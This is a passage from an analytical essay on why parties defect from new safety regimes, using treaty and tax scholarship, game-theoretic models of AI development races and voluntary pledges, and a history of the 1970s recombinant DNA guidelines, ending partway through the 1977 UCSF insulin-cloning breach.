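# Voluntary compliance and the incentive to defect when a new safety regime is first applied

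## What a new safety regime asks of those it governs

A safety regime is a set of rules for one hazardous activity, along with any bodies and procedures that check and enforce them. Such regimes cover nuclear power stations, oil tankers, gene-splicing laboratories and, more recently, the companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence. Governments and industries tend to write these rules after an accident or a scare, and the rules often take effect before the inspectors, tests and penalties are ready. In that early period, a regime works mainly because the people under it choose to follow it. Scholars of treaties and of taxation have argued for decades about how far anyone can count on that choice.

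The word "regime" comes from the study of international relations. In *Structural causes and regime consequences*, the political scientist Stephen Krasner defined regimes as principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures around which the parties' expectations converge. On a regime's first day, the rules exist but the parties don't yet know what to expect of one another.

### The basic terms

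Suppose an angling club, worried about its lake, limits each member to two trout a day. The limit, the logbook at the gate and the warden who reads it make up the regime. Its *first deployment* is the period from the day the rules first apply until a serious breach has tested their enforcement. For the club, it ends when the committee has to decide what to do about a member caught with nine trout. If the club never catches anyone, it will still be in first deployment after twenty years.

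*Voluntary compliance* means following a rule that no authority can or will enforce, as when an angler fishing alone under a two-trout limit puts the third trout back. *Defection* means breaking or abandoning a rule to gain an advantage while others keep it. An angler who takes the third trout home is defecting, and that trout is there to take because everyone else has been putting theirs back. Defection can be secret, like this, or open, as when a member resigns from the angling club and fishes from the neighbouring field.

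*Verification* means gathering evidence on whether the parties keep the rules, as the warden does by counting fish at the gate. *Enforcement* means imposing costs on a party found to have broken them, such as a month's suspension. A club can have either without the other. If the warden counts every fish but the committee never suspends anyone, the club has verification without enforcement. *Self-reporting* means the regulated party supplies the evidence of its own compliance, as when the warden goes home and members fill in the logbook themselves.

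The *enforcement gap* is the difference between what a rule forbids and what the regime can detect and punish. Speeding is a common example. Chayes and Chayes (1993) observed in *On Compliance*, an article on why states keep their treaties, that average speeds on American interstate highways were perhaps ten miles an hour above the limit and that police seldom pursued drivers within that margin. They concluded that a regime's task is to keep deviance within acceptable levels, not to make everyone obey. That seems right for speeding, since one more fast driver changes little, but it is less reassuring for an activity in which a single breach could cause most of the damage.

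Feldman (2025), in *What Is Intrinsic Compliance Motivation?*, defines voluntary compliance as compliance that occurs without state coercion. Feldman considered counting only people who want to comply, but rejected this because people act from several motives at once and outsiders cannot observe those motives. The definition also suits companies and governments, whose motives are, if anything, harder to discern.

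Levi (2019), in *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs*, calls compliance "quasi-voluntary" when the law requires it but people comply out of confidence in the government and a sense of obligation. On Levi's account, that confidence depends on a government keeping its promises, acting fairly, and showing that it can and will punish free-riders. A new regime can make promises and try to be fair, but it has no record of punishing free-riders, so compliance with it is closer to purely voluntary than it would be under an established regime.

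### Pledges, statutes and treaties

The weakest form of regime is a private pledge, in which a company announces a rule for itself. For example, Anderson Morris reported in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI companies to slow down development* that OpenAI had followed its rival Anthropic in promising independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Customers, staff or investors may complain if a company drops its pledge, but the company can usually change the rule because it wrote it.

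A pledge made to a government has a more powerful audience but not necessarily more legal force. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 without taking on new regulatory requirements, and President Trump described the accord as morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves". A signatory that breaks its pledge does risk displeasing an administration that could legislate later or buy from another company. How much that risk matters to the signatory depends on whether it thinks the administration is checking.

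Many statutes rely on self-reporting, even though courts can ultimately enforce them. Income tax is a familiar example. According to a report in Tax Notes on research into tax evasion, the US Internal Revenue Service could audit only a small percentage of taxpayers even with a bigger budget. It relies largely on what the rest declare. A court can compel obedience only after somebody has detected a breach, brought a case and won it, and nobody has done that in the first months of a new statute.

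Chayes and Chayes explain that international law binds a state only with its consent, and that a tribunal can settle a dispute over what a treaty means only if the parties agree to go before it. Many treaties also allow states to withdraw. The Cold War arms control agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union let either side withdraw at short notice if extraordinary events jeopardised its supreme interests.

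Chayes and Chayes did not think this made treaties weak. States spend years negotiating them, so the final text reflects what the parties want, and officials then follow it by routine because weighing the pros and cons again every week would take a lot of work. A treaty also changes how other states see a forbidden act. They argued that if the Soviet Union had built a missile defence system with no treaty in place, the United States would have made some limited military or political response, but building the same system in breach of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty would have damaged every area of relations between the two countries. I see no reason to doubt that this restrains governments much of the time.

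They also conceded that a state's incentives when it negotiates may differ from its incentives when it must comply, which is the basis of the case for worry. The same holds for a company that signs a pledge in a quiet year. In all four kinds of regime, then, early compliance depends on parties who could break the rule and probably escape any penalty for a while.

### What is missing on the first day

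A legislature can set a high fine on a law's first day, but trained inspectors take years to recruit, and their absence matters more than a low fine would. Feldman reports a common finding that people respond more to the probability of detection than to the severity of punishment. He cites experiments by Kinneret Teodorescu and colleagues in which frequent inspection with small fines worked better than an economically equivalent policy. This evidence concerns individuals and applies only loosely to large companies with legal departments, which may weigh a big fine more coolly.

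The regulated parties are often short of trained people too. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, only about half the member states had fully met their duty to report annual consumption, according to Chayes and Chayes. Most of the others were developing countries that could not produce the figures without technical help. This makes cheating easier to hide, because a report withheld on purpose looks the same as one a country was unable to produce.

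Without agreed measurements, a party can choose a measure by which it complies, and may do so sincerely. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to test parts of a space-based missile defence without breaching the ABM Treaty, which prohibited testing the "components" of such a system. A special legal unit in the Defense Department reviewed each proposed test against intricate internal rules and concluded that the items could not perform as components, usually because of limits on their power or other design features. The rules were secret, and no Soviet lawyer had seen them. Chayes and Chayes doubted that Washington would have accepted Soviet tests justified in the same way. The White House accord leaves parties similar room to choose their own measures, since it names no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted.

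A lack of precedents invites parties to test the limits of the rules. The ABM Treaty required early-warning radars to stand on the periphery of a country's territory and face outward. The Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometres inside its border. It was debatable whether these were on the periphery, and the United States did not react. The Soviet Union then built one at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, some 700 kilometres from the nearest border, and years later admitted that this was a breach. Some observers thought the earlier American silence had contributed to the choice of site, though this is speculation, as Chayes and Chayes say. The United States tested limits too. In the early years of the 1972 SALT I agreement on strategic arms, it put opaque shelters over missile silos during modification work, despite a promise not to impede verification by deliberate concealment.

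A new safety regime also has no record of imposing penalties. *Responsive Regulation and Taxation* (Braithwaite, 2007) describes a tax authority's options as a pyramid, with persuasion and education at the bottom and coercion at the top. Most taxpayers comply at the bottom, knowing that the top exists. A new authority may have the same options on paper, but a party deciding whether to comply has never seen it use the coercive ones and has to guess whether it would. A cautious party may assume that it would and obey, while one with a great deal to gain from defecting has reason to test it.

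Finally, a party that doesn't know what the others are doing may break the rule even if it wants the rule to succeed. An angler who suspects that everyone else is filling a cooler gains little by putting fish back. Such doubts can also lead to a looser agreement. Chayes and Chayes note that essential parties may refuse strict terms if they doubt that others will comply.

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what anyone can build, are in this position. They compete for customers, investors and researchers, and Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom that makes the risks worse. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he added that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or required, to hold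 it back when something looks wrong. Many of those involved would like a common limit. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, had asked the US government to help build the tools to slow development if necessary. But a developer that holds back alone loses ground while its rivals' models still pose the same dangers, and American companies and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would hand the lead to China, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Because laws take time, Amodei proposed that companies meanwhile set standards together voluntarily, with outside evaluators working inside each company to verify them, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

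### The cases and how to compare them

Older regimes have existed long enough to show what happens after the rules are first applied. The historical cases here concern gene splicing, biological and nuclear weapons, whaling, oil tankers, nuclear power, chemicals and the ozone layer. Each had to have a record good enough to date at least some of the main events, and rules that imposed a burden on the parties. The AI policies, laws, pledges and treaty proposals of 2023 to 2026 follow these cases.

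The second requirement answers an objection that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) raised to the optimism of Chayes and Chayes in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* States choose which treaties to sign, so a high rate of compliance may mean only that they signed easy ones. The paper illustrates this with a school board member who cuts rehearsals by 75 percent, counts as few wrong notes at concerts as in a district that made no cuts, and decides that rehearsals are useless, though the orchestras may simply have switched to easier music. The compliance rate does not measure what the paper calls *depth*, the extent to which a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Shallow rules reveal little about defection because states have little to gain by defecting.

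The main bias in the cases, that undiscovered breaches leave no record, is harder to remove. In a 1993 footnote, Chayes and Chayes wrote that the parties to the international whaling convention had "complied fully" with their quotas, and that whale numbers had crashed because the quotas were too high. The Soviet Union's falsified catch reports had not yet come to light, so two careful scholars mistook a lack of recorded breaches for compliance. Any regime that looks successful may have similar hidden breaches. Average delays between breach and discovery will also come out too short, because they exclude breaches that nobody ever found. Historians bias the cases in the other direction by writing more about regimes that failed spectacularly than about those that worked quietly. The cases therefore cannot show how often new regimes fail.

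Four dates make it possible to compare how safety regimes fail: when the rule came into force, when the first serious breach took place, when someone outside the offending party discovered it, and when the regime's members repaired the weakness it exposed. The time between the rule coming into force and the first serious breach indicates how long voluntary compliance held. A long delay before discovery suggests poor verification, while a long delay between discovery and repair means that the parties knew of the problem but could not agree to fix it or did not care enough to. Some dates are approximate or unknown, and the later dates are still blank for some AI rules, either because no serious breach has happened or because nobody has found one.

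## Why the temptation to defect may peak when compliance matters most

The dates of a breach record when a party defected but don't explain why it chose that moment. A rough way to analyse the choice is to compare what the party gains by breaking the rule with what it stands to lose if someone catches it. The party defects when

G − H > p(F + V)

G is the gain from breaking the rule, and H is the harm the party expects the breach to do to itself, such as an accident in its own laboratory. On the other side, p is the chance of detection, F is the penalty, and V is the value of continued cooperation, which the party loses if the others find out and stop cooperating with it. Scholars of cooperation call V the *shadow of the future*. It is smaller when a party cares little about later years or expects to need its partners less. The condition leaves out the harm a breach does to everyone else,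 which is why people set up safety regimes.

### The condition in numbers

Suppose several developers of a dangerous technology have agreed to limits, and that further development would lead to a decisive capability, one that would let its holder stop worrying about how the others respond. The numbers below are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Situation | G | H | p | F | V | G − H | p(F + V) | Choice |
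|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, far from the decisive capability | 10 | 0 | 0.2 | 20 | 40 | 10 | 12 | Complies |
| Near the decisive capability | 60 | 0 | 0.2 | 20 | 10 | 60 | 6 | Defects |
| Near it, with better detection and a larger penalty | 60 | 0 | 0.8 | 80 | 10 | 60 | 72 | Complies |
| Near it, and afraid of harming itself | 60 | 55 | 0.2 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 6 | Complies |

Early on, the party complies mostly because it values future cooperation, and its incentive to comply is only slightly stronger than its incentive to defect. Near the decisive capability, the gain from defecting is six times larger and future cooperation is worth a quarter of what it was, so the same inspectors and fine are far from enough to deter defection.

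Better detection alone would not be enough, because even if inspectors caught every breach, the party would lose only 30 against a gain of 60. If only the penalty were raised, it would have to exceed 290, which may be more than any court could collect. Raising both detection and the penalty would work at much more plausible levels.

Developers' fear of harming themselves also restores compliance without inspectors, but it depends on how much harm each one expects. A developer that puts the harm at 50 instead of 55 compares 10 with 6 and defects. If several developers are close to the threshold, whether the limit holds depends on the least worried of them.

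### Two claims about timing

People who worry about new regimes often conflate two independent claims. One is that temptation peaks when a regime is new, because its inspectors are untrained and nobody has seen it punish anyone (low p and low F). The other is that temptation peaks near the dangerous threshold, because the prize is large and the winner will no longer need its partners (high G and low V).

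Suppose a lake has a fishing limit and its trout are worth the same every year, so that G = 10, F = 20 and V = 40 throughout. In the first summer the warden is new and p is only 0.1. An angler gains 10 by cheating and expects to lose only p(F + V) = 6, so he cheats. Once the warden knows the lake and p reaches 0.5, the expected loss rises to 30 and the angler stops. The temptation was greatest at the start, even though the example has no threshold.

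Suppose governments limit a dangerous technology ten years before anyone can reach the decisive capability. The developers comply at first, as in the top row of the table. If the regime uses those ten years to train inspectors and establish serious penalties, it may hold when the gain reaches 60. Otherwise, the breach comes in year ten, when the regime is no longer new in the ordinary sense.

The two peaks coincide only when governments or companies first apply a regime at the threshold. Their inspectors and penalty are then untried just when G is highest and V lowest, and the party compares 60 with 6. The argument that temptation is greatest when compliance matters most therefore applies only to regimes that start late. It is also a reason to start early, though an early start helps less than it might seem to. While nobody has much reason to break the rules, there will be no serious breach,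 so the regime may reach the threshold without ever having punished one.

### Bargaining first, then enforcement

Formal models make it possible to check which parts of this reasoning depend on the invented numbers. Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) models two states that must first agree on a deal and then keep it. Each state prefers a different one of two possible deals, but both prefer either deal to none. During the bargaining, they hold out against each other until one gives in, and both suffer losses while they have no agreement.

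They then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains in the short run by cheating whatever the other does, although both lose if both cheat. A cheat keeps its advantage until the other side detects the breach and responds. After that, neither ever cooperates again. For two equally powerful states and an even split of the benefits, the deal holds if

rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c) / (a − ½)]

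where r is the rate at which the states discount the future, Δ is the time it takes to detect and answer a breach, a is the yearly gain from cheating while the other side complies, and c is the yearly cost to each state when neither cooperates.

With c at 1 and a discount rate of 10 percent a year, the deal can survive a detection lag of almost seven years if cheating brings in 2 a year. If cheating brings in 10 a year, the longest tolerable lag is about a year and a half. That limit falls to three and a half months if the states also start to discount the future at 50 percent a year. An inspectorate that takes two years to notice a breach would therefore be adequate when cheating brings in 2 a year but too slow when it brings in 10.

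Fearon's main result is that patience makes states bargain harder, because they will benefit from a better deal for longer. He agreed with earlier theorists of cooperation that patience also helps with enforcement, since patient states have more to lose by cheating. With his illustrative costs and a discount rate of 10 percent, the expected wait for an agreement is one year in the slowest case, and halving the discount rate doubles the wait. He cautioned that the result may not hold where negotiators can choose among many compromises, because bargaining theory gives no clear answer there.

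Parties patient enough to keep a good agreement may spend years arguing over its terms, and each year of delay means the regime starts closer to the threshold. Parties that expect no agreement to be enforceable have little reason to negotiate seriously. Fearon predicts that they will avoid talks, discuss how to make monitoring feasible, or sign something vague for political purposes.

Fearon also considered whether cooperation must collapse near the end of a repeated game. If both sides know which round is the last, neither fears retaliation afterwards, so both cheat in that round. Knowing this, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Fearon thought the problem mattered little because small changes to the game remove it, such as leaving the players unsure when the last round will come. The arrival of a decisive capability could be a last round of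 this kind, and uncertainty about its date should then help sustain cooperation. But a developer can see its own results before its rivals can, so it may know that the end is near while they still expect years of cooperation.

### Racing with and without a deal

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much care rival teams would take if each wanted to build the first powerful AI and there were no safety regime. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise ends in a disaster worth 0 to every team. A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between them, so at full enmity (e = 1) a rival's success is as bad as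 a disaster.

When n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, a team that cuts its safety slightly raises its chance of winning in proportion to 1/μ, and winning is worth its safety level times the enmity, e. But with probability 1/n it would have won anyway, and then the cut only makes its victory more dangerous. The two effects balance when safety equals μ/(en). If that figure is above 1, teams choose full safety. With μ and e both at 1, two teams run a 50 percent risk of disaster and five teams run an 80 percent risk. With two teams, halving the enmity brings the risk to zero.

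Less intuitively, knowing more about capabilities usually increases the risk. With two teams at full enmity and μ at 2, the risk is zero if nobody knows any team's capability, 33 percent if each team knows only its own, and about 42 percent if every team's capability is public. When the ranking is public, the leading team takes only as much care as its lead allows, so a close race is dangerous. But at low enmity, when cutting corners helps a team a lot, it can be safer for teams to know one another's capabilities than for each to know only its own.

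This complicates verification, because inspectors who reveal how far each developer has got might increase the danger even as they make defection easier to detect. But the model has only one round, so it leaves out the possibility of using that information to punish a defector. A regime could try to report whether a party is keeping the rules without disclosing its progress. This is easier for procedural rules, such as testing before release, than for a cap on capability, which inspectors cannot check without measuring the capability.

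*The IAEA Solution*, a 2022 draft by Stafford and Trager from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, models a race between two states over many rounds. Both accumulate knowledge of AI, and one is ahead. In each round a state can pay to do research, which may produce a discovery or an accident that hurts both. Any discovery might be the decisive one, which brings its owner a lasting benefit and its rival a lasting loss. The leader can also offer a deal in which it shares an older discovery each time it makes a new one, and the laggard does no research. If either breaks the deal, the race resumes for good.

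In one of Stafford and Trager's worked cases, the deal holds only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the gap is one, the laggard prefers to race, and if it is three or more, the leader is too safe to bother sharing. This pattern appears when ordinary AI advances are moderately valuable and the decisive prize is large. When ordinary advances are worth little, a big enough gap always prevents a race, because a laggard with no hope of catching up stays out. Lower stakes can also prevent a deal. When Stafford and Trager reduced the loss from coming second, the leader no longer minded a race enough to share anything, whatever the gap.

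The draft also shows how the value of cooperation can collapse. Suppose the leader pays the laggard in money instead of knowledge. The laggard falls further behind while it collects the payments, until it is no longer a threat and the leader can stop paying. V in the defection condition then falls because the leader no longer needs the laggard. A laggard that foresees this will rejoin the race while it can still compete, and if the leader expects that, it may never start paying. Sharing knowledge avoids the problem by keeping the laggard close enough to resume the race.

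Stafford and Trager also let the laggard research in secret and found that some deals survived without perfect monitoring, for example when the decisive discovery was likely to be many rounds away or accidents were very damaging. This fits the claim that temptation grows near the threshold, but only when comparing different races. Within any single race in the model, each discovery has the same chance of being decisive, so neither state ever learns that it is close.

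Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, proposes that the probability of defection is at most 1/(1 + fξτ), where f is how often audits take place, ξ is the severity of the penalty and τ is the time until the next agreed milestone. If f times ξ is 5, this ceiling rises from 9 percent two years before the milestone to 67 percent about five weeks before it. Young offers an intuition for the formula but no proof, and the ceiling can rise without defection rising, so the formula is more a statement of the threshold claim than evidence for it.

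### Pledges that carry a penalty

The parties in these models choose their strategies deliberately. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) instead models a population of 100 developers who tend to copy whoever is doing well. Developers meet in pairs and race for a large prize. Working safely costs money and takes longer, but working unsafely carries a risk of a disaster that wipes out the unsafe developer's benefits.

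If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast as safe work, the outcome depends on how risky the unsafe work is. When the risk is above about 78 percent, developers choose safety without any encouragement. When it is below about 33 percent, unsafe work leaves the developers as a group better off. Between those figures, they would do better if all worked safely, but unsafe work spreads anyway. A regulator would like to penalise unsafe work only in this middle range, but it seldom knows the risk of a new technology in advance.

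Han and colleagues let developers decide before the race whether to make a safety pledge, which takes effect only if both developers make it. A developer who pledges and then works unsafely can face a sanction that slows it down, while a developer who refuses to pledge faces none. They included developers who pledge and cheat, developers who openly refuse, and developers who pledge, keep their word and punish partners who don't.

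The pledges reduced unsafe work in the middle range without suppressing it where the risk was low. Developers who kept their pledges worked safely only with partners who had also pledged, so those who openly refused gained no advantage over them. But when punishing a cheat slowed both sides equally, developers who pledged and then broke their word could survive in the population.

This is qualified support for voluntary regimes, since developers choose whether to pledge but are bound once they do. The sanction also slows violators down in a race that speed wins, whereas a fine might be trivial compared with the prize. Two assumptions make the result look more favourable. The first is that a partner can see an unsafe move and respond in the next round, so detection is close to certain. The second is that a disaster harms only the developer who took the risk, so the finding that unsafe work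 is sometimes better for the group ignores any harm to the public. Stafford and Trager object to this evolutionary approach on similar grounds. They argue that it replaces strategic choice with a process that weeds out unsafe developers, whereas real failures would hurt others as well.

### Do parties defect on purpose?

The defection condition assumes that a party weighs a breach before committing it. Chayes and Chayes instead attributed most treaty breaches to ambiguous wording, governments' limited capacity to do what they had promised, and social or economic changes beyond anyone's control. If they were right, heavy penalties would mostly fall on parties that misunderstood the rules or lacked the means to follow them. A regime would do better to settle disputes about meaning, pay for technical help and make everyone's conduct visible.

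They adopted the working assumption that states generally comply with treaties because it was useful for improving treaties. They did not claim that compliance statistics proved it. Anyone counting, they pointed out, would have to decide how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They regarded the opposite view, that states break treaties whenever it benefits them, as an assumption too.

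Downs and colleagues objected that states mostly sign easy treaties, and supported this with a model of a tariff agreement. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent. If they agree to cut them by 5 percent, the threat of two periods of retaliation deters cheating. Deeper cuts need longer retaliation, because the gain from cheating rises faster than the benefits of the treaty. Even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. States that know this will avoid agreements they can't enforce.

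They also listed breaches that are hard to blame on confusion or incapacity, such as Japan's secret violations of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. In trade, they noted, governments strengthened enforcement as the rules became more demanding. The arms agreements at the end of the Cold War were harder to explain, since they made deep cuts with little provision for punishment. They argued that the Soviet political system was disappearing at the time, so nobody can say how many weapons it would otherwise have built. They also conceded that changes in technology, prices and ideas had done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution combined.

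When a technology changes quickly, the depth of an agreement governing it changes too. Downs and colleagues suggest estimating what a party would have done without the treaty from either its position at signing or the trend beforehand. A rule that freezes a capability at today's level requires no change measured against today's position, but a large one measured against the trend. The same rule may barely constrain a developer in its first year and severely restrict its plans by the fifth. Good compliance in the early years is therefore weak evidence about compliance later.

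The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they are mostly describing different sizes of temptation. Ambiguity and incapacity probably do explain most breaches when the gain is small, since there is little reason to cheat, but relying on good faith would be reckless when the gain is large. The two sides still disagree about exposure. Chayes and Chayes argued that a high probability of discovery deters a deliberate violator even without sanctions, because it reduces the expected benefit. Downs and colleagues replied that exposure matters because of the reaction it provokes. Near the threshold in the worked example, a defector certain to be exposed but facing no formal penalty would lose 10 and gain 60, unless the others could use the warning to take some of that gain away.

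### Penalties that escalate

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed the same pyramid of persuasion and coercion that Braithwaite later described for tax authorities. The regulator starts with persuasion and escalates, as far as withdrawing a licence, only while the offences continue, then eases off when the offender reforms. This handles both kinds of offender, because a firm that misunderstood the rule gets an explanation and a firm that was calculating the odds faces harsher sanctions if it keeps offending.

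Cooperative enforcement depends on repeated encounters. According to *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, firms must care enough about future dealings with the enforcer to give up a short-term gain from evasion, and institutions must provide suitable sanctions. A developer about to obtain a decisive capability may care too little about those future dealings, unlike a factory that expects inspections for the next thirty years.

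Suppose the first offence brings a warning worth 1, the second a fine of 20 and the third a penalty of 80. A party near the threshold needs to offend only once. With p at 0.2 and V at 10, it compares a gain of 60 with an expected loss of 0.2 × (1 + 10), or 2.2. Escalating penalties suit late paperwork or a badly designed test. For an irreversible breach, the regime has to make its heaviest penalty available for the first offence, and preferably detect preparations in time to stop them. Proposals to enforce AI treaties through computer chips aim to catch preparations in this way.

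### Greed and fear

A party may break a rule out of greed, to get ahead of others who comply, or out of fear, because it expects others to break the rule and doesn't want to be left behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the usual case for racing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans across all cognitive tasks. Two countries each score 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Racing therefore scores higher whether the rival holds back (4 against 3, which is greed) or races (2 against 0, which is fear).

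Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this picture because racing also endangers the racer, since an uncontrolled AI or a preventive war would harm even the country that came first. This harm is the H in the defection condition. Only the order of the payoffs matters, as they say, but subtracting 1.5 from both payoffs for racing illustrates the effect. A country that races alone now gets 2.5, less than the 3 from mutual restraint, so greed no longer gives it a reason to race. Fear still does, because racing alongside a rival brings 0.5 and holding back alone brings 0. They allow that racing may be warranted against a rival that is certain to race, but they consider such certainty implausible and point out that a country can influence what its rival does.

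Fear that others are cheating can lead a party to defect long before anyone nears a threshold. In the top row of the table, the party complied because it valued future cooperation at 40. If it believes that the others are already cheating, it has no cooperation left to lose and V is zero. It then compares a gain of 10 with an expected penalty of 4 and defects, although the rule, the inspectors and the prize are unchanged. With these numbers, it complies only if it thinks there is at least a 75 percent chance that the others are complying. Downs and colleagues describe something similar in international fisheries, where governments saw little reason to make their own fishermen obey rules that other countries were likely to break.

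A party tempted to defect by greed needs to face a larger expected loss from defecting, but one tempted by fear may need only good evidence that its rivals are complying. Verification can supply that evidence even if the regime never fines anyone. A new regime has no such evidence yet, so fear is likely to be the greater danger in its first months. Greed is likely to become the greater danger as the decisive capability comes within reach.

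## The recombinant DNA rules and the race to clone the insulin gene, 1974–1982

Molecular biologists followed one safety rule in 1974 but broke another in 1977, although both covered much the same work and many of the same people. Scientists make recombinant DNA by splicing genetic material from one organism into genetic material from another. They usually join the gene they want to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they multiply, so a flask of bacteria soon holds a vast number of copies of the gene.

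### The deferral of 1974

In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to splice DNA from a monkey tumour virus into bacteria. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, feared that the bacteria might spread harmful genes and phoned to talk him out of it. Berg dropped the experiment. Two years later Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Stanley Cohen of Stanford showed how to splice genes into bacteria, and other laboratories began asking for plasmids. According to Time's *Doomsday*, some requests came from scientists planning the kind of experiment Berg had dropped.

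Berg and ten colleagues responded with a public letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), which Science published on 26 July. They asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that might make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs, and experiments with DNA from animal tumour viruses. Boyer and Cohen, who were among those best placed to do the work, both signed. The signatories conceded that the danger was potential rather than demonstrated and that waiting would delay some worthwhile research. They also called for an international meeting and asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American biomedical research, to write guidelines.

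Researchers seem to have complied with the deferral. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls it "universally observed". Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a history written for a US bioethics commission, says only that there were no known violations. The second wording is safer because nobody was inspecting laboratories.

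There are still good reasons to think that most scientists complied. In terms of the defection condition, the gain from cheating was small and the chance of detection was high. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and those that wanted to start had to ask the pioneers for materials. A scientist who cheated would have gained little without publishing, and publishing would have revealed the breach to every colleague. American offenders would also have risked their standing with NIH, which funded most of them. The wait lasted only about seven months, and rivals were waiting too. Cook-Deegan adds that many scientists were sincerely worried about the hazard.

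### Rules with a funder behind them

About 150 scientists, 60 of them from outside the United States, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether to continue the deferral. They replaced it with graded containment, which the National Academies describe as safeguards tailored to the risks of each experiment. The safeguards included physical containment, meaning more secure laboratories for riskier work, and biological containment, meaning the use of weakened bacteria and of plasmids unlikely to spread between bacteria. An NIH advisory committee immediately adopted the conference's draft statement as interim rules for NIH-funded research.

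NIH issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976. They specified which laboratories and plasmids scientists could use for each class of experiment, and NIH had to certify a plasmid before anyone used it. The lead scientist on each project had to report problems in writing to NIH and to the university's safety committee. NIH could withhold grants from offenders, but it had no authority over a company spending its own money.

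Oversight relied mostly on self-reporting. NIH's recombinant DNA office described itself as "desperately understaffed" and often told laboratories about certifications by phone. Critics also complained that scientists were writing their own rules. Time reported that David Hogness led the subcommittee that drafted the guidelines while he was splicing fruit-fly genes into bacteria himself.

### An uncertified plasmid at UCSF

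The insulin gene was an obvious target because diabetics were injecting animal insulin, which often caused allergic reactions, and bacteria carrying the human gene might produce a better supply. Teams at UCSF, Harvard and the City of Hope hospital near Los Angeles were racing to clone an insulin gene, and UCSF's team began with the rat's. There was money at stake as well as prestige, since Boyer had co-founded the gene-splicing company Genentech in 1976. *UCSF Community Mourns the Loss of William J. Rutter* (Boeger, 2025) called the UCSF team's result the first major triumph of genetic engineering.

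William Rutter, chair of UCSF's biochemistry department, led the work with Howard Goodman. Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher who had arrived from Germany six months earlier, did the cloning. By January 1977 NIH had certified only two plasmids for use with mammalian DNA. The UCSF team had tried one of them without success and was waiting for NIH to certify pMB9 or pBR322. Two researchers in Boyer's laboratory had designed pBR322 to be easier to use and, they believed, less likely to spread.

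NIH's committee approved pBR322 provisionally in mid-January but wanted more safety data before the director certified it. Boyer phoned his laboratory from Miami with the news, and a colleague there phoned Ullrich, who didn't know that approval and certification were different. Ullrich told Rutter that he had heard pBR322 was approved and that he intended to use it. Rutter agreed without checking. Another postdoctoral researcher, Peter Seeburg, used the same plasmid to clone the gene for rat growth hormone.

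| Date in 1977 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15–17 January | NIH's committee provisionally approves pBR322, and Ullrich soon starts using it |
| 4 February | Ullrich and others learn at a laboratory meeting that NIH has not certified it |
| 1 March | An NIH official confirms this to Goodman at a conference in Utah |
| 2 March | Ullrich confirms that he has cloned the rat insulin gene |
| 9–15 March | Goodman talks to the drug company Eli Lilly and to Genentech |
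| 16–19 March | Rutter phones DeWitt Stetten, a deputy director of NIH |
| 5 or 19 March | Ullrich destroys the bacteria (the team gave both dates) |
| 18 April | NIH certifies pMB9 |
| 9 May | Rutter submits a paper to Science that names pMB9 as the plasmid |
| 23 May | Rutter and Goodman announce the cloning to the press |
| 7 July | NIH certifies pBR322 |
| 9 September | A reporter's call alerts NIH's recombinant DNA office |
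| 30 September | Science publishes the story |

The misunderstanding explains what happened in January but not what happened after 4 February. Ullrich made no new clones after that date, but the team kept growing and analysing its existing clones until at least 3 March. UCSF's safety committee later told NIH that there was "no satisfactory explanation" for this.

Rutter never sent NIH the written report that the guidelines required. He testified years later that he had worded his call to Stetten to convey the facts without making formal disclosure necessary. He and Stetten agreed that the clones should be destroyed. The chairman of UCSF's safety committee found out only in May, from rumours passed on by a laboratory technician. He raised the matter at a meeting in June, but the committee didn't learn enough to recognise a violation.

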